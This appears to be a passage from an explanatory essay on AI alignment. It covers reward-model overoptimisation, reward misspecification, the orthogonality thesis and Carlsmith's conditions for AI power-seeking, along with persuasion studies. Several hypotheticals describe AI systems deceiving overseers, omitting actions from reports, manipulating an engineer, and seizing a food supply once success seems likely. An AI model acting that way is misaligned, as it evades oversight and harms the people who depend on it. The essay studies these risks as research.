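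Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of people, and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models, which researchers call policies, against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and some had 6 billion.

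They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes to produce higher-scoring answers. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy's by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

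reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how much the early optimisation helps, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

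With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 answers and rises by 25%. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. They chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

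They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping. They liken this to a proxy that omits something people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They also calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining the reward model on fresh data over k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final gold score, which supports updating it regularly.

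In theory, a proxy's errors can make further optimisation useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If large errors are very rare, the highest-scoring options are still good. If enormous errors are common enough, they account for most of the highest scores, and choosing more selectively makes the result worse. That analysis covers a simple model. But Majka and El-Mhamdi found in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) that when extreme values of both goal and error are rare, the conclusion holds even if the two depend on each other.

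### Later measurements

Later work has supported the general pattern and revised some details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. But the decline isn't always permanent. In some best-of-n sampling experiments, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the true score fell or stayed flat at first, then rose suddenly as the number of samples grew.

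Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fitted very well. It implies that optimisation should increase only as fast as the logarithm of the data. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm. It also implies that extra data buys improvement slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41%, and doubling it would take a trillion.

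The most relevant revision concerns the size of the policy, the closest thing in these experiments to capability to act. Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, but their 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as the 1.2-billion one, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tried only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried four, and found a different pattern when the reward model reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion one peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. The effect of more capability therefore seems to depend on which reward model the policy is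 trained against.

None of these experiments measures how well the policy itself models people. A reward model is the trainer's model of human values. The policy learned about people separately, from its training text, and might have been able to predict that its long, repetitive answers would annoy them. A falling gold score shows that the policy's behaviour followed a faulty proxy, but doesn't show that the policy modelled people poorly. Gao and colleagues add that their set-up misses any gap between raters' choices and what people really want, because an artificial rater stands in for the people. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for systems that could.

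### Sudden shifts as agents become more capable

Gao's curves are smooth, so a developer could in principle see the decline coming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where it was sudden. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these settings and made the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger. In five cases, the larger agents did worse by the true measure. In four of those five, performance dropped sharply at a particular size as the agent switched strategies. The researchers call these changes "phase transitions".

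In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars merging onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for high average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars a little, but larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp for good. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived.

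In the COVID-19 simulation, the proxy included public health and the economy but left out political backlash against restrictions. The larger agent imposed strict rules early, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. It kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but its rules might have provoked public unrest.

The nine cases partly support the contrast between missing and misweighted values. Four of the proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and larger agents did worse with only one of these. The other five measured something different from what the designers wanted, or measured it in only part of the simulated world, and larger agents did worse with four of them. But a misweighted proxy in the Atari game, which had not made larger agents do worse, did harm when an agent trained on it for longer. Nine cases are also too few to establish a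 rule.

Checking a proxy in advance would probably not have caught most of the failures, because the proxy and the true measure were positively correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

In the more recent *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), language models visibly exploited a faulty evaluator only once they were large enough to show, when probed directly, that they could model what it would accept. This ability was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the corresponding base models, in all three model families tested at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike earlier experiments, the study measures the agent's own understanding, but only of the evaluator, which an agent can understand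 without understanding human preferences.

More capability doesn't always mean more exploitation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds results in both directions. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long programming tasks, is among the clearest evidence against a simple upward trend. It compares an agent's score on tests it can see with its score on hidden tests of whether the program works. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap.

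These results probably differ from Pan's because the agents had different things to learn from. The traffic agents had only the proxy, so greater skill helped them raise average speed without helping them infer that passengers wanted to get home. The programming agents had a written specification, and the stronger ones were better at working out what it was for. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so a developer who relied on those alone could not have distinguished the strong models from the weak ones.

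## How a capable system that does not care about human preferences could cause a catastrophe

A programming agent can understand exactly what its specification is for and still write code that does something else. A system that does not care about human preferences fails in the same way, but with great power to act.

### Understanding a preference without sharing it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect an AI system to understand its makers without being moved to do what they made it for. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares such a system to a woman who studies evolutionary biology. She learns that natural selection shaped her to leave descendants, but she does not then devote her life to donating eggs.

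The general principle is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. (Two things are orthogonal if they can vary independently.) In *Orthogonality*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. He may find cubes dull, but if he is clever he will get very good at making them. A second mind could have the same skill but no family to feed, with its calculations about cubes driving its actions directly. It would need no more intelligence than he does, because the calculations are the same. It could also work out which action would be kindest, and get full marks in an ethics exam, but it would still choose the action that produced the most cubes.

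A capable system would not normally replace a pointless goal with a better one, because it evaluates any change of goals by the goals it already has. Suppose the water controller whose only goal is to cut leakage could rewrite itself to care about the residents. It would predict that the rewrite would lead it to keep their taps running and that leakage would rise, so the rewrite would be a mistake by its current goal. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to match somebody else's preferences, but its designers would have to give it that goal first.

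A system can predict what people will object to without making any moral judgement of its own, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids. This is true even if, as some philosophers hold, nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some pull against it. A moral realist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, might expect a superintelligent system to go further, discovering the moral truth and acting on it.

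The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which minds are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it does not imply anything about how hard it is to build an AI with a particular goal. It means we can't count on every sufficiently intelligent system being kind, but we need a separate argument to expect an unkind one.

### When the goal comes before the understanding

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made such a case in 2013 in reply to critics who thought the problem would solve itself. One of them, Richard Loosemore, had argued that a system confused enough to read "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to become powerful. The critics also thought that if the system did know what people meant, its makers could simply tell it to do that.

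Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent system would know what its makers meant, but replied that "the genie knows, but doesn't care." The makers have to put a goal into an early version of the system, which he called the seed, before it is clever enough to understand them, so they can't use the mature system's understanding to write that goal. The seed then improves itself in whatever way serves the goal it was given. When it later comes to understand what its makers meant, that knowledge doesn't change its goal.

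The makers might try to avoid this by telling the seed AI to adopt their true wishes as its goal once it can understand them. But they would have to define "our true wishes" in terms the seed can use. Suppose they define them as whatever makes the makers report that they are satisfied. The mature system will understand that they meant something better, but it will still work to produce those reports. Bensinger argues that if the makers could write the instruction correctly, they would already have solved the problem they hoped to leave to the system.

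He later explained why he expects a system's beliefs to improve without much help, but not its goals. A system with false beliefs about chemistry makes predictions that fail, and the better reasoning that corrects those beliefs also helps it understand economics and people. A system with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal, so failed predictions don't reveal the problem. One critic replied that developers can penalise a bad choice in training as easily as a bad prediction, and can make finer corrections as the system learns. For example, a model that has learned never to lie could then learn that it is all right to lie to a murderer. Bensinger answered that training gives the same score to a system with the intended goal and to one that has a different goal but has worked out that behaving well will serve it. The critic is right that training shapes behaviour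 in great detail, but it is still unclear which goal lies behind that behaviour.

Bensinger was picturing programmers who write a goal into a system that knows very little. Developers of language models first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human text, so it already has a workable idea of what "helpful" means when they begin training it to behave as an assistant. This weakens the part of Bensinger's argument that depends on timing. Developers still have to connect the model's understanding to its choices, and they have no simple way to check that they have connected the right part of that understanding.

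### Three ways to disregard what people want

A system can fail to act on its understanding of people in three ways. Suppose it scores each plan like this:

score = gain on the task − w × predicted objection

Here w is the weight it gives to people's objections. A trained system probably won't contain such a neat formula, but the formula shows where the three differ.

An overriding system, such as the knowing controller of the water supply, predicts the objection correctly but has a w of zero. An underweighting system has a w that is above zero but too low. It will give up a small gain to avoid upsetting people, but not a large one. An unasking system, like the water controller of that name, never calculates the last term, so its w has no effect.

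Underweighting human preferences can still be dangerous, though it sounds the least alarming because the system cares about people a little. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little care has to be aimed at the right thing. For example, a system with a weak preference for fewer complaints could satisfy it by disconnecting the complaints line instead of fixing the problems people call about.

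### Carlsmith's conditions for seizing power

Indifference alone does not make a system fight people. In a later series of essays, Carlsmith describes three groups of other conditions that must hold before an AI system seeks power in a dangerous way.

The first group of conditions is about agency. The system must be able to make plans, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider plans in which it "goes rogue", that is, seeks power in ways its makers did not intend. The second group is about motivation. The system must aim to bring about some result in the world, over a timescale long enough for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to break into a data centre, because it wouldn't have time to use the extra computers.

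The third group is about incentives, which Carlsmith thinks people often analyse too loosely. It isn't enough that power would be useful for something the system wants. Going rogue has to be better, by the system's own lights, than its best alternative. He compares an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on four things: how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Carlsmith calls these non-rogue satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion. One simple way to combine them is that a system will go rogue if

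p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

where p is its chance of success. If its inhibition consists only of the weight it gives to people's objections, the overriding and underweighting systems differ in that one term. The table uses invented values of 100 for ambition, 80 for failure aversion and 20 for satisfaction, so a system goes rogue wherever the entry is above 20.

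| System | Value of going rogue at p = 50% | At p = 65% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding (inhibition 0) | 10 | 37 | 82 |
| Underweighting (inhibition 40) | −10 | 11 | 46 |
| Gives objections enough weight (inhibition 100) | −40 | −28 | −8 |

At a 50% chance of success, all three systems cooperate. The overriding system acts against people once its chance of success passes about 56%, and the underweighting system does so at about 71%. The change comes only from their greater power, since their motives stay the same. With these numbers, an inhibition of 80 or more would keep a system cooperating even if success were certain.

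More power can also make an inhibition less effective. A system that is averse to lying but has many ways to take control may find one that requires no lies. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe assume a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Fear of failure and aversion to the means would then hardly deter the system, so it would need only to see some benefit in having taken over. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could end up in this position, but thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed.

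He expects the conditions on agency and motivation to be met by default, or nearly so, because companies want AI employees that can plan and carry out long projects. He is less sure about incentives. Developers can work on both the system's motives and its options, which they can change by making a takeover less likely to succeed or cooperation more rewarding. Societies use both approaches to prevent crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking shops.

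### From a profit target to a fight over the food supply

Suppose a grocery chain puts an AI system in charge of its buying, prices and deliveries, and tells it to raise profits over the next five years. The system finds that profits would rise most if it bought up the region's mills and cold stores and then charged whatever hungry people would pay. The directors would forbid this, so the plan works only if the system first moves the company's money and its own software out of their reach.

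The overriding system predicts the directors' reaction and uses that prediction to choose when to act. It finishes the transfer the weekend before the board meets, and the directors learn about the plan when they can no longer log in.

The underweighting system behaves well for years. In its first year it rejects a scheme to cheat the dairy farmers, because the scheme would earn little and infuriate a lot of people. The directors are pleased and give it more to run. By the fourth year it handles most of the region's food, a takeover would almost certainly succeed, and the gain is far larger than any it has turned down. The system predicts stronger objections too, but gives them too little weight to offset the gain. It had not been faking its good behavior, but the directors would still have been wrong to rely on its record.

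The unasking system removes the requirement for a director's signature because purchases that need one take nine days longer than the rest, not because it intends to harm the directors. It sells the lorries that served the villages because serving them is expensive. When the finance director freezes an account, the system has to plan around her, which means predicting what she will do next. It has the knowledge to do this, and may now use it against her just as the overriding system would. An unasking system that plans well is therefore likely to start making forecasts about people as soon as they resist. Whether the conflict then stops depends on whether it gives those forecasts any weight.

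If any of these systems ran a whole continent's food trade, people could starve before anyone restored supplies, as they would starve under the tree planter.

### Barnett's argument from language models

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could give sensible answers to most everyday moral questions. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

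Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, specifying them and caring about them. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligent system to be unable to understand people, and he did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values. His claim was about specification, meaning an explicit function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person.

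Barnett thought MIRI had once expected it to be hard to get a machine to tell good outcomes from bad. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for their mother to get further away from the centre of a burning building. A machine that grants only the literal wish might hurl her out of it. A safe wish would have to mention her life, her health and a great many other things. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, since Mickey's instruction had left out other things he cared about. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to make mistakes like the broom's. He offered to bet that they would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

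Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that since 1996 he had not expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because, if what people want is complicated, something complicated has to get into the system's preferences, which he regards as much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine would need but which were never the main difficulty. He conceded that he hadn't expected GPT-4 and would have phrased his older essays more carefully if he had.

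Bensinger replied that a very short program can also telephone a random stranger and ask what is good, yet nobody thinks such a program would make a superintelligent system safe. He asked exactly how GPT-4's answers would help. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas developers can build a language model into the system and let it draw on everything the system knows. Soares pointed out that he had already warned, in the abstract of his paper on value learning, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them. He added that GPT-4's answers were not in a form one could give to a superintelligent optimiser.

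Barnett seems right that specification used to look harder than it does now. Few people would still try to write out by hand everything the broom should avoid. But he acknowledges that having a function people can consult does not give a system the motive to follow it. Good answers to ordinary questions also do not show that the function would stay reliable when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest. The reward models Gao and colleagues studied gave useful scores until optimisation against them went too far. Barnett accepts that strange errors could appear under extreme optimisation, and hopes that large numbers of well-behaved, human-level systems would help people deal with them.

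Another comment in the thread explains why better understanding might not make the right motive more likely. The more a system knows about the world, the easier it becomes to specify any goal in terms of what it knows. Both "what the residents want" and "what the residents will say they want" become simple to specify. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that earns a high score, the system's goal depends on which of the two is simpler.

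### Human concepts that arrive early

Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the order in which a language model learns things makes it more likely to acquire human motives. Evolution could not have made humans want to maximise their genetic fitness as such, because for most of their history they had no concept of it. A language model learns the concepts of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early, before developers train it to act as an assistant. He accepts that a system can have a concept without caring about it, but he thinks a concept is more likely to become part of the system's motives if it is already there when training begins to shape them.

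Carlsmith offers three kinds of evidence. First, researchers who look inside AI models often find representations that people can recognise, though he warns that they may be finding mainly what they can recognise. Second, it has been surprisingly easy to make models behave well with fairly basic training. Third, this good behaviour has carried over reasonably well to situations unlike those in training. He complains that people worried about AI count each strange failure as evidence for their view, but don't count the many cases where nothing strange happens as evidence against it.

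Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If AIs are trained on human data* that training on human text makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but not by enough to matter. They compare this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their spelling, which improves their chances enormously, though they will still fail. In their view, training produces a tangle of drives that happened to earn high scores. Some of these drives may be loosely related to kindness, but an AI that has them could still pursue something quite unlike what people mean by kindness, especially after it has become much more intelligent and its circumstances have changed.

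The analogy with typing monkeys assumes the point in dispute. A monkey types at random, whereas developers repeatedly correct a language model that already has the concepts they are trying to teach. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also make this objection to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. But a child starts with a human brain, so upbringing doesn't have to produce the child's values on its own.

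Carlsmith's optimism rests only partly on AIs having human-like motives. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if people could see them clearly, but he argues that strangeness matters much more for some jobs than for others. If an AI pursues its own vision of the future with enormous power, small flaws in that vision could ruin everything. If it only has to follow instructions and refuse to seize control, its reasons for refusing can be odd, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would but are reliable enough for many practical uses.

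In the table's terms, Carlsmith wants a strong inhibition against going rogue, whatever it consists of. He acknowledges that its origin still matters for safety. People find it harder to predict how an alien motive will apply in a new situation, and a system that also has long-term goals may look for a route to power that its inhibition does not cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain systems smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

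### What each side would expect to observe

Both sides expect advanced models to do well in an ethics exam, so a good result isn't evidence for either. Yudkowsky and Soares say this directly when they discuss chatbots that encourage users' delusions. *AI-Induced Psychosis* notes that the same models readily agree that they shouldn't encourage delusions.

Failures should be more informative about a model's motives. If training produces alien drives, some failures should serve purposes that make little sense to people, whereas if human concepts shape the motives, failures should look like familiar vices. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they say fit the theory of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the model extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues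 find every item on the list distinctly human. Carlsmith, too, had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for a truly strange goal when he wrote, though he warned that this could change fast.

Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the listed behaviors, because flattery, blackmail and cheating can be explained without alien motives. But this is less comforting than they suggest, because a system with an ordinary human desire to win and far more power than any human would also be dangerous. A system that doesn't care about human preferences doesn't need a strange goal to cause harm, and the grocery system's goal was simply profit.

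The two sides also disagree about what will happen as systems change. If Carlsmith is right, good behaviour should mostly carry over when developers give a model new tools and unfamiliar tasks. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and fixing problems, as they have with each generation of language models, because systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure only once a system is powerful enough to win against humans. They consider a friendly chatbot weak evidence of safety, both because it is not yet that powerful and because developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

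Soares made one prediction about later models. If developers trained one only on pre-1990 text and asked it what a superintelligent machine should do, he did not expect it to see how hard the question is and suggest an indirect answer, such as working out what people would want if they knew more. He called this only a loose test of the ability he had in mind, and it would measure a model's insight into values rather than its motives.

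Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with no testable predictions about today's systems is unfalsifiable. By the same reasoning, they say, one could suspect a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits of planning to poison the office. This is a fair complaint about how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because a system that would override people can have a good reason to behave well while it is weak. In the table, the overriding system cooperates at a 50% chance of success, as the well-motivated one does. The colleague is easier to trust partly because she would gain nothing from poisoning anyone and would almost certainly get caught.

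## When a better model of people makes a system more dangerous

Someone who brings home-made biscuits to work may know that a colleague is allergic to nuts. She can use that knowledge to protect him by leaving nuts out, or to try to kill him by adding them.

An AI system can use its predictions about people to respect their wishes or to get around them. Suppose a system that controls a water network predicts that the chief engineer will object if it shuts a district's valves. A helpful system leaves them open or asks her first. A system that aims only to cut leakage can use the same prediction to shut them on her day off, leave the closure out of its weekly report, or persuade her that the old mains are about to burst. A more accurate model of her makes each of these tactics more likely to work.

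Teaching a system what people want also teaches it ways to manipulate them, because the two kinds of knowledge overlap. If a system has learned that an engineer worries about burst water mains, it can use that fact to work out what she wants and also to choose a lie she is likely to believe.

### The case for leaving people out

Some researchers have therefore suggested building powerful systems that do not model people at all. Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and MIRI, made the fullest case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and the designs look good. If the system knows about trains but not about people, that is decent evidence that they are good. If it also models the people who will judge the designs, it may have found ones that merely look good to them.

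Invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 69% chance of being good. If the system knows the reviewers well enough to get 80% of its bad designs past them, that chance falls to 22%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If the system instead used its knowledge of people to work out what passengers need, and 80% of its designs were good as a result, the chance would be 97% with the original approval rates.

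Kumar and Garrabrant compare the first two systems to a student who studies the subject and one who studies only past exam papers. They admit that leaving out a model of people doesn't remove the problem completely. Whenever reviewers reject a design and engineers adjust the system, the process slightly favours versions that fool the reviewers. But these adjustments happen far less often than the system's own search for designs, so the pressure towards fooling reviewers is weaker.

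Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about bugs. Developers may have a sound plan for a safe system and still make a mistake in building it. Kumar and Garrabrant think a faulty system will probably do less harm if its behaviour doesn't depend on what people want or fear. They also worry that other actors could threaten a system that cares about people by threatening those people, and that a very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

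Yudkowsky had earlier proposed such a system on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He called it a "behaviorist genie", after the psychologists who refused to discuss what goes on inside the mind. It would model materials and machines in any detail, but minds only in a few crude ways that its designers had approved. He hoped this would make it harder for the system to deceive its programmers or redesign itself, while leaving it able to do something important with technology.

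He described two ways to build one. The system could detect when a problem was starting to involve minds and switch to an approved model. Or its designers could use only algorithms they understood and have people approve each new subject before the system thought about it. The second method would require constant vigilance, and it would break down if the system requested a new model of a human every second. Christiano commented that the idea seemed unlikely to become relevant, so it wasn't worth much thought while more urgent problems remained.

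A later proposal, STEM AI, would confine a system to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train it on abstract technical problems and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Such a system could still do useful work, such as predicting how proteins fold, which requires no model of people. But it could also develop goals that conflict with human ones, or build a second system that does model people. And it couldn't help researchers work out how to align AI with human wishes, so it might speed up the technology for building dangerous systems without helping anyone control them.

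### What such a system gives up

Keeping a system ignorant of people protects them from manipulation, but it can make a system that was only unmotivated to respect their values incapable of doing so. A behaviorist genie in charge of planting machines wouldn't trick the farmers, but like the tree planter, it might not foresee their objections. Kumar and Garrabrant list impact penalties among the safety methods that don't require a model of people, but concede that the penalties make most sense for systems that act directly in the world, which are likely to need such a model.

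A system without a model of people would also be less useful. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that had learned without a model of human players did very well when paired with themselves. Paired with a simulated human, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that simulation. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The difficulty extends beyond this simple game to any job that involves working with others.

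Even for a purely technical task, someone has to say what to make and what to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how a system that could prove theorems or build things atom by atom would lead to a better future if it had no information about what people wanted from it. People could write the instructions themselves, but every detail they add to make an instruction safer also gives the system information about them. For example, the instructions for a transit system have to account for human bodies and working hours, and even a set of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever composed it.

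Keeping information about people out of a system also conflicts with another way of making it safe. Many researchers want people to check how a system reasons, as well as whether its answers are right, and to reward reasoning they approve of. That feedback teaches the system about its overseers. A developer who wanted to avoid this would have to judge the system by its results alone, and might miss dangerous reasoning that happened to produce a good result, such as a sound bridge design.

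Competition makes the restriction even harder to maintain. Language models learn from human writing, and their ability to interpret what users mean is a large part of why companies can sell them. A company that gave this up would probably lose customers to one that didn't, unless governments restricted both. The proposal is most convincing for narrow technical work, where a model of people improves the result little but adds a fair amount of risk. It is much less useful for a system that has to run a hospital or a water supply.

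### Almost the right values

Brian Tomasik sets out an extreme version of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about bugs, the near-miss argument, in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. According to this argument, a system with almost the right values could produce a worse future than one whose values are unrelated to ours. A paperclip maximiser would kill everyone, but its goal would give it no particular reason to create minds that suffer. A system told to fill the universe with happy creatures would create a great many minds, and if its idea of happiness were slightly wrong, they might all be severely depressed.

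In Tomasik's starkest example, a system contains a perfect description of human values, V, but a single error reverses the sign, so it maximises −V. The more accurately the designers described what people value, the worse the outcome, because the system would aim more precisely at what people most dread.

OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. The accident shows that such a bug can get past competent programmers, though this one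 did little harm because the model could only write text.

Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), argued that designers should keep well away from any system that a small error could cause to produce a "fate worse than death". He considered a decoy, in which designers would tell the system that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If an error then reversed the sign of the system's goals, it would cover the universe with harmless paper. He rejected this because a system that could edit its own goals might notice that such papers were likely only because of the decoy, and delete it. He preferred not to give an early system a full account of human values. Its makers could label death and everything worse than death as "bad", so the system would have no description of the worst outcomes to aim at.

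Tomasik also asks whether teaching a system to oppose suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. Success could remove only that millionth, while an error that reversed the sign of the system's goal, making it seek suffering, could produce the maximum. If the chance of such an error were more than one in a million, the expected harm would outweigh the expected benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim to know the answer.

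There are good reasons to doubt that near misses are worse in general. Tomasik points out that a system with roughly human values might refuse to create the most extreme agony. A paperclip maximiser would simulate tortured minds if that helped it make paperclips, and it could threaten people with torture to get its way. A flawed system might also misunderstand consciousness and so create fewer conscious minds. Designers can guard against a reversed sign in the goal by having separate teams write the goal and compare results.

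Near misses may also be unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, imagine a superintelligent system that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost certainly stop the system before it acted on the omission. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reversed sign, because that mistake takes no skill to make. The near-miss argument is therefore a strong reason to rule out a few specific errors, but a much weaker reason to prefer a system that knows nothing about human values.

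### What persuasion experiments have measured

Manipulation is relatively easy to study because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they talk to a machine. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which were told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

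The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In the experiment that included a follow-up, over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining every technique that worked would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

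In one study, tailoring an AI's arguments to each listener, as many people fear AI will do, made them more persuasive by an average of less than half a point. The researchers tried three methods. They put the person's views and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, and used such details to choose the most promising replies.

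| What changed | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model had information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second network picked the replies most likely to change minds (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |

The gains come from different comparisons, so they can't be added up. The fourth row is the most direct evidence that a better model of people makes a system more persuasive. The second network was a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of belief. It made a small open-source model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It helped the leading commercial models much less, by 0.63 points on average.

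These results suggest that knowing how people in general respond helps a persuader more than knowing a few facts about one of them. Keeping users' personal data from a model would therefore do little to make it less persuasive. But the experiments used only nine pieces of demographic and political information. An assistant might learn far more from years of someone's messages, and the experiments don't show how persuasive that could make it.

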